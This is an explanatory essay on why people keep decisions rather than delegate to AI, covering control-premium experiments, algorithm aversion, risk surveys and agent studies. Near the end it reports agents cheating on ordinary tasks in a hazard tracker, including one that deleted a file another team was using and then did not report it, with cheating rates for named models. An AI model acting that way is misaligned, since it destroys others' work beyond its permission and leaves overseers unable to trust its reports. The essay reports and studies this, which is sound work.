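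Both players can gain from a swap because they value the chips differently. Say one player values a red chip at 30 cents, another values it at 70 cents, and both value a green chip at 50 cents. If the first player gives the second a red chip for a green one, each gains 20 cents. If they swap ten of each, each gains $2, so players who stick to small, cautious trades earn less than they could.

Each group played three games in random order, with a different form of help in each. The Advisor recommended a move, which the user could change. The Coach commented on a move the user had drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the user could see its reasons but could not veto the move. All three ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users could ignore the AI and play by hand on any turn.

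| Help available | Share of possible gains the group captured | Offers made with AI | Preferred for future games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% (earlier study) | none | 21% |
| Advisor | 54.3% | 55% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 43% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 49% | 19% |

In the paper's summary, Zhu and colleagues report a significant increase in group earnings only for the Delegate. Taken alone, the Delegate's improvement over groups without AI has *p* = 0.033. But they tested three kinds of help, which made a chance result more likely, and *p* rose to 0.10 after they corrected for this. Another limitation is that the groups without AI came from an earlier study.

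Comparing the Delegate with the Advisor avoids the second problem, since the same 81 groups used both. The difference is 7.8 percentage points, or about 2.3 standard errors based on how much results varied between groups. The Delegate therefore probably produced better results than the Advisor, though the size of the advantage is uncertain.

When participants had more than two options, 79% wanted some kind of help from AI, but 81% chose an option that left the final decision with them (the Advisor, the Coach or no AI). The dice and tax studies, where 74% preferred to do the task themselves, had no option like the Advisor. Some of that 74% might well have taken advice if they could have kept control of the task.

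Participants used the Advisor and the Delegate at similar rates, although more than twice as many said they preferred the Advisor. They let the Delegate make 49% of their offers when it was available, and made 55% with the Advisor. These choices affected a bonus that averaged $4.50. Participants couldn't choose between the two within a game, so the figures don't measure which one they would have picked, but they do suggest that most had no strong objection to delegating a move.

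People's stated reasons weren't all about control either. When Zhu and colleagues sorted the written answers into categories, the most common reason for choosing the Advisor was that it helped people perform well, although the paper's discussion presents full control as its main attraction. People who wanted no AI at all were mainly concerned with control and trust. They also began with the lowest confidence in their own ability to play, so they don't seem to have refused help because they thought they were unusually good.

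### What happened to the AI's offers

Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's advantage to a "human filter". Offers made with AI were bolder, at about 12 or 13 chips compared with 10 for manual offers, and led to more valuable trades. In Advisor games, an accepted offer made with AI created $3.20 for the two traders combined, compared with $2.68 for an accepted manual offer.

Many of the AI's suggestions never reached the other players. People made 45% of their offers in Advisor games without using the AI. When they used it, they changed 29% of the offers it recommended, more often making them smaller than larger. Only 31% of people changed their draft after reading the Coach's comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, people kept their first decision 96% of the time.

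This shows that people often passed over good suggestions, but it doesn't explain the Delegate's advantage very well. People ignored the Delegate too, and made slightly more of their offers by hand when they had it than when they had the Advisor. Their changes to the Advisor's offers reduced the size by only about half a chip on average. Accepted offers made with the Advisor were worth almost as much as the Delegate's ($3.20 compared with $3.29), and there were nearly as many of them (158 compared with 160).

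About half of the difference in total value between Delegate and Advisor games came from the number of trades, which was 352 in Delegate games and 324 in Advisor games. Most of the rest came from offers people made by hand, which were worth $3.11 in Delegate games and $2.68 in Advisor games. Filtering the AI's offers can't directly explain the difference in offers made by hand.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that better bargainers were more likely to play by hand when the alternative was the Delegate. They find this more likely than players learning to make better offers from the Delegate's bolder ones, because Advisor games had just as many good AI offers without the same effect. The Advisor may also have made people fussier, which would help explain why there were fewer trades. Its users accepted only 40% of the offers they received, compared with 50% for non-users in the same games.

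Delays may also have played a part. The model took more than ten seconds to respond, and players had 60 seconds to make an offer. Advisor users had to wait for the recommendation and read it before deciding, while the Delegate made the move itself.

It also wasn't clear that delegating benefited the person who did it, even though the group gained. In Delegate games, people who never used the AI for offers each captured 21.8% of the gains available to the group, slightly more than the 20.1% captured by those who did use it. Players chose for themselves whether to use it, so this difference doesn't prove that delegating was a bad move. But a player could benefit from other people's Delegates while keeping control of their own chips, much as a player in the collective-risk game could benefit from other people's generous agents.

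### What participants knew about the AI

In simulations, groups made up entirely of AI agents captured 59.5% of the possible gains, compared with 53.7% for groups of people. Zhu and colleagues left this out of the instructions because they didn't want to push participants towards delegating. Participants who preferred the Advisor may therefore not have known that the AI played better than people did.

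Participants would have struggled to tell from their own results that they earned more on average with the Delegate than with the Advisor. The difference was about 70 cents per person per game, which luck could easily hide. Based on a rough calculation from the spread of results, only about three in five groups would have earned more in their Delegate game than in their Advisor game.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but think algorithm aversion fits better. They argue that uncertainty about the AI's ability doesn't explain why people would actively prefer to be able to override it. But uncertainty does explain that preference if overriding is useful precisely when the AI might be wrong.

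Someone who doesn't know how good an adviser is has good reason to want to see the advice before acting on it. If they can recognise a bad recommendation, they can reject it when using the Advisor but not the Delegate.

People who trusted AI more before the game used it more in all three modes, which is some evidence that beliefs about the AI mattered, although the correlation was modest, at about 0.25. To separate the two explanations, experimenters could tell a random half of participants how the AI's results compared with people's. If the Advisor were just as popular with the informed half as with the rest, ignorance of the AI's ability would be a poor explanation for the preference.

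## The value people place on control itself

People in the bargaining study may have kept the final decision because they liked being in control or because they doubted the AI. Economists separate the two by asking people what they expect to earn from each option, then observing which they choose. If someone keeps control despite expecting to earn less that way, overconfidence can't be the reason.

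### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) used a quiz to measure the value people place on control. They paired each participant with a stranger who would answer different questions. Participants saw every question for 15 seconds and estimated how likely the person assigned to it was to get it right, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. Participants then chose between pairs of bets, one paying $20 if they answered a particular question correctly and the other paying $20 if their partner answered a different one correctly.

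Say a participant gives herself a chance *p* of being right and her partner a chance *q*. If control is worth *v* dollars to her, she bets on herself when

20*p* + *v* > 20*q*

With *p* at 50% and *q* at 55%, betting on herself costs $1 in expected winnings, so she does it only if control is worth more than $1 to her. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because both bets pay either $20 or nothing.

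By their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control. People with accurate beliefs would have bet on themselves only half the time, so overconfidence accounts for the rise from 50% to 56.4%, and the control premium accounts for the further rise to 64.9%.

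The gap between 56.4% and 64.9% probably overstates the premium, though. In the working-paper version (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), the 64.9% comes from 22 people who never estimated any chances. The other 86 saw their own estimates on the screen as they chose. They bet on themselves in 59.9% of decisions, whereas their estimates implied 56.3%, a gap of under four percentage points. Owens and colleagues think this smaller gap understates the premium, because it is awkward to pick the worse bet while looking at the numbers. But the people who gave no estimates may also have been more overconfident, and with only 22 of them, the difference between the groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

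People's preference for betting on themselves also depended on how much it would lower their chance of winning. When the two chances were within ten percentage points of each other, participants bet on themselves in 65.8% of decisions, compared with the 53.8% implied by their estimates. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, almost everyone took the better bet.

The 8% ($0.62) and 15% ($1.19) figures are two estimates of the same average premium. The lower estimate sets a person's premium at zero unless they chose a worse bet at least once. By that rule, only 18 of the 69 people in the calculation paid to stay in control, and 45 had a premium of zero. But 26 of those 45 faced at least one exact tie, and 19 of the 26 bet on themselves every time.

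Many people who won't pay for control will therefore still take it when it is free. It was nearly free in the dice and tax studies.

Unlike delegating to an AI, betting on the partner in the quiz saved no work, because everyone had to answer their own questions whichever bet they chose. The premium measures how much people like their pay to depend on themselves, which isn't quite the same as how much they like doing the task.

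### Putting a price on a decision right

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied a choice closer to delegation. A principal had the right to choose between two projects and decide how much effort to put in. Effort was costly but raised the chance of success, with an effort of 60 giving a 60% chance. She could pass this right to an agent, who would then choose the project and pay for the effort. Bartling and colleagues asked each principal for the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision.

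In one of their games, a principal who kept the decision received 220 points if her preferred project succeeded and 100 if it failed, minus the cost of her effort. Her best choice was an effort of 60, which cost 36 points and gave her an average of

0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136

An agent would choose the project he preferred, which paid her only 190 points if it succeeded. If he put in an effort of 40, she would average

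0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136

A principal who cared only about her average earnings should therefore have delegated to any agent whose effort was at least 40. Suppose she insisted on at least 60 instead. Delegating to an agent who chose 60 would earn her 154 points, but she would consider that no better than earning 136 by making the decision herself, so the decision right is worth 18 points to her.

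This calculation ignores risk. To allow for it, Bartling and colleagues later showed each principal her two options as plain lotteries, without mentioning who was deciding, and asked for the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. On average, principals valued the delegation lottery 16.7% more than the lottery from keeping control. They had treated the two as equal when keeping control came with the right to decide, so that right must have made up the difference. The right had a positive value for 83% of principals. Its estimated size depends on the method, and comparing average payoffs directly gives a difference of only 7.1%.

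Doubling all the payoffs roughly doubled the value of the decision right. That is some reason to expect a control premium outside the laboratory, although participants earned only about 75 Swiss francs each and people might behave differently with their savings. The right was also worth more when the principal and agent wanted similar projects, so people weren't keeping it only to win a conflict. Superstition about their own luck doesn't explain much either, since 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their results.

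### Computer advisers, gains and losses

*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used computer algorithms as agents, whereas the experiments above used people. Fifty participants repeatedly picked one of two coloured shapes. In some rounds the right shape won £10, and in others it avoided a loss of £10. There was no rule to discover, so participants were right half the time. After some practice, they could hand each choice to an algorithm, a different one each time, and they knew its success rate and fee before deciding.

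Participants delegated in only 29% of rounds, although delegating was the better option in half of them. They chose for themselves in almost half of the rounds in which the algorithm would have done better, but delegated in only about 5% of the rounds in which they should have chosen for themselves.

In rounds with gains, a guess was worth £5 on average, but the typical participant would delegate only to an algorithm worth at least £8.15. That person would have turned down a free algorithm that was right 80% of the time. Overconfidence explains part of this, because participants thought they picked the right shape 57% of the time. After allowing for that belief, the control premium was £2.50 in gain rounds and £3.53 in loss rounds. The two premiums didn't differ reliably, so there was no sign that participants were more willing to delegate when a choice could go badly, to spare themselves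 regret.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked for one overall estimate of accuracy at the end, but participants saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone could rate themselves at 57% overall and still feel sure about a particular pair, especially after instructions to look for a rule that might not exist. The quiz has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

Participants also estimated how often they had made the right decision about whether to delegate. Their estimates were accurate on average. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take this to mean that people knew they were losing money by keeping control, which goes a little far, because a person can know that they got 70% of these decisions right without realising that nearly all their mistakes were refusals to delegate. Individuals' estimates also matched their results only loosely, with correlations of 0.27 for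 gains and 0.38 for losses.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may value choosing because it usually pays off. People tend to know their own needs, and someone who acts for themselves learns what to do next time. This habit could persist even in a task with nothing to learn, such as guessing between random shapes.

### Power, independence and self-reliance

In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) examined why people value control. They repeated Bartling's experiment with 274 principals in France and Japan and considered three motives. Power is the wish to decide for someone else. Independence is the wish not to have someone else decide for you. Self-reliance is the wish to carry out your own decision, whether or not anyone else is involved.

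To separate them, Ferreira and colleagues varied the agent that principals faced. Some faced a person, others faced a bot (a simple computer program), and a third group faced a bot that made decisions for a person, who was paid according to the result but had no say in the decisions.

| Agent | Motives that could apply | Value of control, France | Value of control, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Power, independence, self-reliance | 41 points | 19 points |
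| A bot acting for a person | Power, self-reliance | 42 points | 31 points |
| A bot alone | Self-reliance | 37 points | 41 points |

Subtracting one row from another gives the value of each motive. In France, for example, power was worth about 42 − 37 = 5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Self-reliance was the only motive with a clearly positive value in either country. People wanted to keep control of the decision even when no other person could take it from them or be affected by it.

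"Self-reliance" here covers every reason for not delegating a decision to a bot, including dislike of bots. Japanese principals valued control about twice as much when the alternative was a bot as when it was a person, a gap that aversion to machines would also produce. The French results show no such gap. The bot also poorly represented a capable AI, because its effort was set at random.

### People who would rather not choose

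An average preference for control can hide people who would rather not have it. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) measured the preference separately for each of 1,422 people. They first had each person compare two lotteries. One gave a 75% chance of 1,600 points and otherwise 600. The other gave a 50% chance of a larger prize and otherwise 600, and the experimenters adjusted that prize until the person had no clear favourite.

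They then offered each person a series of prices for choosing between the two lotteries themselves instead of letting another participant choose. Each person valued the two lotteries equally, so the other participant's competence and intentions didn't matter, and anyone who paid was paying only to make the choice themselves.

Of participants, 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, 19.1% wouldn't pay either way, and 27.1% would pay to have someone else choose. On average, those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the lottery's expected value, and those who wanted to avoid choosing would give up 9%. Across everyone, the average premium for choosing was 5%, smaller than in the quiz or the project game. Freundt and colleagues think their method removes more of the practical reasons for wanting control.

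In a further experiment, people could leave the choice to a coin toss instead of a person. The average amount they would give up to choose for themselves fell from 67 points to 33. So some people seem to mind another person deciding for them, a motive that Ferreira and colleagues didn't detect. If so, people might resist delegating to an AI agent less than to a human one. But a coin has no judgement, and people may think of an AI as more like a person than a coin.

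Some of these people may have been avoiding randomness instead of protecting their autonomy, and Freundt and colleagues say their data can't fully separate the two. They also found that how much people would pay for control was almost unrelated to their answers on standard questionnaires about it, including one on the desire for control. Such questionnaires may therefore be a poor way to predict what people would give up for control.

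### Human and AI agents side by side

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payoffs, one about hiring and one about forecasting. Each participant could delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human agent. Participants used both less than they should have, even after learning that the agents performed better than they did. They were also more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human, the opposite of what we would expect if distrust of AI were holding them back.

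The comparison is useful because a wish for control should apply to both agents. Roughly,

reluctance to use the AI = wish for control + distrust of the AI

reluctance to use the human = wish for control + distrust of the human

Subtracting one from the other cancels out the wish for control. The difference would be positive if people distrusted AI in particular, but it was negative. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions.

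The result is good evidence against a special penalty for AI in these two tasks, but weaker evidence that distrust plays no part. People could distrust both agents but distrust the human more. They could also doubt the claim that an agent performs better, or accept that it does better on average and still think they could spot the exceptions. Some people may also particularly dislike having another person decide for them, as the coin experiment suggests, which would lower delegation to the human and make the AI look more trusted than it is.

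### When people see an algorithm make a mistake

The best-known evidence for algorithm aversion comes from experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2015. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

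A wish for control doesn't easily explain why people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Someone who simply likes deciding should be reluctant to delegate from the start. One bad forecast may well change what they think of the algorithm, but it shouldn't change how much they enjoy being in charge. Mistakes can't fully explain the reluctance to delegate either, because Bobadilla-Suarez's participants were reluctant without ever seeing whether an algorithm had chosen correctly.

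Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* interprets this as a preference for authorship, meaning that people want some part in producing the result. A small adjustment gives little protection against a bad forecast. For example, if an algorithm predicts a score of 80 for a student who will score 50, a user who can change the prediction by at most two points can only reduce the error from 30 points to 28. Someone who accepts the algorithm on those terms probably cares about having a say.

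In written answers to the survey about AI agents in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, participants often wanted the AI to do much of a task while they stayed involved or made the final decision. These are only stated preferences, but they fit the popularity of the Advisor in the bargaining study.

When someone stops delegating to an AI after a bad result, that is weaker evidence of distrust than it seems. RC Trust found that people delegate more after earning more from delegation, and interprets this as a sign that delegation isn't simply a stable preference for or against AI. But a person who places a fixed value on control would behave the same way. If control is worth $1 to them, they will delegate when they expect the agent to earn them $2 more and keep the task when they expect it to earn them only 50 cents more. A bad result can lower that estimate without changing how much they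 value control.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Several observations would help to distinguish a general wish for control from distrust of AI.

| What the experimenter does | If people mainly want control | If people mainly distrust AI |
|---|---|---|
| Offers an equally good human agent | They are reluctant to use that too | They use the human much more |
| Lets them see the agent make a mistake | They react similarly to a human's mistake and an AI's | They react more strongly to the AI's |
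| Lets them make small changes to the output | Delegation rises a lot | Delegation rises little |
| Convinces them that the AI does better | Most of the reluctance remains | Most of the reluctance disappears |

On the first test, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's results suggest that people want control. Dietvorst's experiments on small changes also suggest this, but his experiments on mistakes point to distrust instead. The last test is harder to judge because telling participants that an agent is better may not convince them.

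How much people value control may also vary between tasks. Schaap, a communication researcher at Radboud University, ran an experiment in which people chose between automated systems that differed in several ways at once. Both the benefits of a system and the control it left to people affected their choices, and the weight they gave to each depended on the context. Schaap argues that these results don't fit a general aversion to algorithms.

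A single experiment could measure both the desire for control and the aversion to AI in dollars. Experimenters would offer the same people a human agent and an AI with identical records, then raise the payment for delegating until each person agreed. Suppose someone needs an extra $1 to delegate to the human and $1.50 to delegate to the AI. The 50-cent difference is the additional penalty for AI. The dollar they want in either case could be a control premium, provided the experimenters have checked that the person believes the agents' records. The experimenters could repeat the offers after each agent makes the same mistake to see whether only the AI penalty grows.

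## Awareness of risk as an explanation

People might also take a task back because delegating it showed them what can go wrong. The risk could be practical, such as an agent putting the wrong date in an email, or moral, such as an agent telling a lie that the person who delegated the task is responsible for. Someone who had never thought about these risks might delegate once, start to worry, and prefer to do the task themselves next time.

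Awareness of risk can explain the preference only if delegating makes people more aware of risk and that awareness makes them less willing to delegate. Evidence for one of these links isn't evidence for the other. For example, a person could discover that an agent sends emails without asking and respond by requiring a preview instead of writing the emails by hand.

Knowing that a task is risky isn't enough of a reason to keep it, because people make mistakes too. If an agent would get the task wrong with probability *a*, the principal would get it wrong with probability *h*, and a mistake costs *L*, delegating adds an expected loss of

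(*a* − *h*) × *L*

Suppose a mistake costs $100, and the agent makes one 3% of the time and the principal 2%. Delegating then costs an extra $1 on average. If both are equally likely to make a mistake, delegating adds no cost on average, however expensive a mistake is. People therefore have reason to keep a risky task only if they think the agent is more likely to fail, or if they would mind its mistakes more than their own. Many people might mind them more, since it is unpleasant to apologise for something one didn't do.

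### Moral awareness in the dice and tax studies

In its interview with Rahwan, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development asked whether participants seemed aware of their moral responsibility. She answered "Yes, absolutely". Her evidence was that people cheated more through a machine than in person, especially when they could give it a vague goal. She compared this to the difference between shoplifting and sending a drone into the shop to fetch the item.

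Rahwan infers what people thought from what they did. The inference is reasonable, because someone who saw nothing wrong with lying would have no use for an excuse and should cheat as much in person as through a machine. But people would also cheat more through a machine if they turned the dial towards profit without thinking about lying. The later experiment in which Engelmann and colleagues relabelled the dial "maximize cheating" doesn't settle this, because the new label both removed an excuse and made clear to inattentive people what they were asking for.

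Rahwan describes delegation as a buffer that lowers people's sense of accountability. If she is right, people who had just delegated should have been less worried about responsibility, which makes moral risk a weaker explanation for their preference for doing the task themselves. They may have become worried later, when they reread their instructions, but the results on guilt are too unclear to show whether they did.

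Rahwan doesn't explain why participants preferred to do the task themselves. She says the researchers had expected people to delegate willingly because it would let them profit from dishonesty without bearing its full moral burden. This deniability would be a reason to delegate again, at least for people who want the excuse.

### Risk and trust across 100 tasks

Surveys give more direct evidence on how risk affects preferences, because respondents say how risky they think a task is. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected 992 usable answers about 100 tasks, ranging from reading bedtime stories to diagnosing cancer. Each respondent considered one task and chose how much of it AI should do: none of it, some of it as an assistant, most of it with a person's help, or all of it. About half imagined doing the task themselves, and the rest imagined asking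 an expert to do it.

Respondents also rated whether someone would have to answer for a failure in their task, whether unpredictable circumstances were likely to cause one, and whether it would do serious harm. After Lubars and Tan corrected for running 25 tests, none of these risk ratings had a statistically significant correlation with how much people wanted AI to do. Unpredictability came closest, at −0.135 in the expert version. Trust in the AI's ability had much stronger correlations, of 0.52 in the personal version and 0.59 in the expert one. Squaring the expert-version correlations shows that trust accounts for about 35% of the variation in how much people wanted AI to do, and unpredictability for less than 2%.

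That doesn't mean people ignored risk. Lubars and Tan measured trust by asking whether the AI could reliably complete the task, which is close to asking for *a*, the agent's chance of failure. Their questions about risk were about the task itself, regardless of who did it. Respondents may therefore have cared about the risk that AI would add, and much less about how risky the task already was.

People will also delegate some riskier tasks if they care less about doing them. Respondents rated scheduling an important business meeting as riskier than reading a bedtime story to their child, but were more willing to have AI do the scheduling. On a scale from 1 (a person does everything) to 4 (AI does everything), scheduling the meeting averaged 3.0 and reading the story averaged 1.8. Only about five people rated each task, so these averages are rough.

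The respondents were also imagining the AI, because in 2019 almost nobody could hand tasks like these over to AI. Lubars and Tan do cite Perkins and colleagues (2010), who found that people relied on automation less as the probability of death increased.

### A clearer effect across 17 tasks

Risk has a larger role in a more recent survey. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 Swiss adults in March 2025 how they would divide 17 tasks between people and AI, using a slider from 0 (entirely human) to 100 (entirely AI). Participants used similar sliders to rate how objective each task was and how high the risks would be if something went wrong.

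| Task | Preferred AI involvement | Risk in case of error | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 67 | 40 | 59 |
| Making a weather forecast | 62 | 41 | 63 |
| Programming software | 62 | 52 | 62 |
| Composing a song | 33 | 25 | 33 |
| Making a medical diagnosis | 33 | 72 | 65 |
| Delivering a court judgment | 22 | 71 | 63 |

Michel and Siegrist then used the averages for the 17 tasks to predict preferred AI involvement from objectivity and risk. Their published table gives the coefficient for risk as −0.07, which must be a misprint, because the confidence interval beside it runs from −1.09 to −0.22. Refitting the equation to the published averages gives −0.66, in the middle of that interval:

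preferred AI involvement = 14.8 + 1.06 × objectivity − 0.66 × risk

If two tasks are equally objective and people rate one as ten points riskier, the equation predicts about 6.6 points less AI involvement in the riskier task. Court judgments and weather forecasts have almost identical objectivity ratings, but court judgments are rated 30 points riskier, so the equation predicts 20 points less AI involvement in them. The actual gap was 40 points, which means people had other reasons for wanting a human judge.

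The result depends on accounting for objectivity. On its own, risk correlates at only about −0.30 with preferred AI involvement, which could easily be chance with 17 tasks. The correlation is this weak because people rated composing a song and writing a novel the least risky tasks on the list but still wanted humans to do most of the work. Without those two tasks, it is about −0.63. Fear of mistakes can't explain why people want a human songwriter, though it may well explain why they want a human doctor.

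Although 923 people took part, the equation is based on only 17 data points. It shows that people want less AI in the kinds of task they consider risky, but it does not show that the people who worry most about a task want the least AI in it. Averaging also removes most of the disagreement between individuals, which helps explain why risk looks so much more important here than in the individual answers that Lubars and Tan analysed.

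When Michel and Siegrist compared individuals, those who thought AI was competent and fair wanted more of it. Whether people thought AI could deliberately do harm made no significant difference. Only a minority rejected AI completely, even for risky tasks: 24% wanted none in court judgments and 13% wanted none in medical diagnosis. The survey recorded stated preferences about imagined uses of AI and did not require respondents to delegate any tasks.

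### Five tasks with OpenClaw

The students who used OpenClaw delegated tasks to it and rated it after each one. Pochampally and colleagues chose the five tasks to differ in privacy, stakes and reversibility. The ratings below are averages on a five-point scale.

| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
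| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

In the last task, the agent had to find the final version of an assignment and check that nothing was missing. A mistake could have led a student to submit the wrong file for a grade, yet this was the task where students least wanted the agent to ask first. The difference from the email task was statistically significant even with only 20 students (*p* < 0.001). Students also trusted the agent less with the email (*p* = 0.005).

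The students wanted more authority over the email, but their wish to check results themselves didn't differ reliably between tasks. In their comments, 18 of the 20 asked for a preview of the email, while comments about the assignment mostly concerned double-checking the agent's answer.

Some students did learn about a risk by delegating. Eight were surprised to find that the agent had saved their schedule as a new file, and one complained that it hadn't mentioned doing so. Several were uneasy that it had read unrelated financial documents while looking for the tuition deadline. But before using OpenClaw, 15 of the 20 had already listed security and unintended actions among their main concerns, and 14 had listed privacy. Pochampally and colleagues don't report asking about the same concerns again afterwards, so we can't tell whether using the agent made the students more worried overall.

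The risk also didn't make the students give up on delegation. None ruled out using OpenClaw again, although nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. They agreed strongly that they would use it in future with the right safeguards (4.45 out of 5), and almost as strongly that it could save them time (4.30). At least in this study, delegation regret made people want to approve the email, and there was no sign that they wanted to go back to writing it themselves.

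### Irreversible and visible to other people

The low rating for the assignment makes sense if people care about whether they can still fix a mistake. Suppose the agent gets both tasks wrong 5% of the time, and that submitting the wrong file would be as bad for the student as losing $500, while a bad email would be as bad as losing $100. The student sees which file the agent has picked and would catch nine out of ten wrong choices before submitting. The expected loss from the assignment is then

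0.05 × 0.1 × $500 = $2.50

The agent sends the email before the student can read it, so the expected loss from the email is

0.05 × $100 = $5

The email is twice as risky to delegate, although a mistake in it would do only a fifth of the damage.

Mistakes that other people can see pose a separate problem. A student can delete an unwanted file from their own computer without anyone knowing it existed. If they send a professor an email that contains a mistake, they can send a second one to correct it, but the professor will still have read both and will hold the student responsible for them.

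Pochampally and colleagues think irreversibility and outside visibility matter more than stakes, but acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes because the email and the assignment differed in several ways. The agent acted in one case and gave advice in the other, and the email went to a person with power over the student. Doubts about the email's quality may also have contributed.

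The researchers add to the difficulty by labeling both tasks irreversible, presumably because a student can't take back a submitted assignment. But the agent only identified the file and never submitted it, so the label doesn't describe what the agent did.

All the students also completed the tasks in the same order, with the email second and the assignment last. Growing comfort with the agent could have lowered the rating for the assignment, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern. The wish to be asked was low for the first task, jumped for the email and fell again right afterwards.

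Pochampally and colleagues call for an experiment that varies reversibility and visibility independently and keeps the stakes constant. For example, an agent could save a private draft, permanently delete a private file, post a comment that the user can withdraw before anyone reads it, or send a message that the user can't recall. If people objected equally to the deletion and the message, irreversibility would be the main problem. If they objected only to the message, its visibility to another person would matter more.

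### How often delegated work goes wrong

Whether people are right to be cautious depends on how often agents fail. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 AI models on long editing jobs in 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. They paired each edit with an instruction to undo it. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merge the files back into one. A perfect model would finish with the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage by comparing the result with the original.

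After 20 instructions with nobody checking the work, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or corrupted an average of about 25% of the content, compared with about 50% for all 19 models. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the models handled with almost no damage. Length also made a large difference, with GPT 5.4 preserving about 91% of documents of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) but only 60% of documents ten times as long.

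Laban and colleagues traced about 80% of the damage to occasional failures that each lowered the document's score by at least ten percentage points. If the damage had built up evenly, a 25% loss over 20 instructions would have meant losing about 1.4% each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had such a failure within the first two instructions in 6.5% of runs, and within the first twenty in 38.1%.

This pattern weakens the idea that delegating teaches people about risk. Someone who tried Gemini on one edit and its reversal would usually see it work well, and might become overconfident. The best models also tended to corrupt content instead of deleting it, and a wrong figure in a set of accounts is harder to notice than a missing page. People may need to delegate many tasks and check the results carefully before they learn how often an agent fails.

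The 25% figure doesn't apply to ordinary office work. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checks and specialised tools. The benchmark measured damage to documents, not whether users got what they needed. The score also compares each model with a perfect result, but whether to delegate depends on how well a person would have done the same 20 edits.

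The figure is also becoming dated. Scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between two versions released 16 months apart, and the newest model tested came out in March 2026. The best models available now would probably do less damage.

Some failures are closer to misconduct than to error. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

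Cheating rates in December 2026 varied widely between models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Gray Swan puts Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The exact order of the models that cheated least is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

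Gray Swan argues that even a low rate matters because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent cheats at 0.8% of opportunities, independently each time, the chance that it cheats at least once in 100 opportunities is

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

At a rate of 4.1% per opportunity, the chance of at least one occurrence in 100 opportunities is above 98%. How quickly a real user would reach 100 opportunities depends on the work, and many tasks have no shortcut worth taking.

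This kind of cheating creates a moral risk that was largely absent from the dice studies, where GPT-4 almost always followed honest instructions. An honest manager who gives an agent access to shared files has more reason to worry, because the agent might do something the manager would never have requested.

The sensible amount of caution therefore varies widely with the task and the agent. With the models of spring 2026, letting an agent make 20 unchecked changes to a long set of accounts was a serious risk, much greater than asking for a single short edit and reading the result. Neither a preference for doing everything oneself nor equal trust in every agent would fit the evidence well.

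### Testing whether awareness changes delegation

The two surveys and the OpenClaw study can't establish that awareness of risk makes people do tasks themselves, because none of them randomly gave some people more information about risk and then counted how many delegated. The surveys recorded how risky people already thought the tasks were, and Pochampally and colleagues gave every student the same agent and the same tasks.

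To test this, experimenters could pay people to update a set of accounts, either by hand or through an agent. They would tell a random half how often the agent makes mistakes and what those mistakes look like. They would then ask everyone to estimate the agent's chance of failure and their own, and offer each person increasing amounts of money to delegate until that person agreed.

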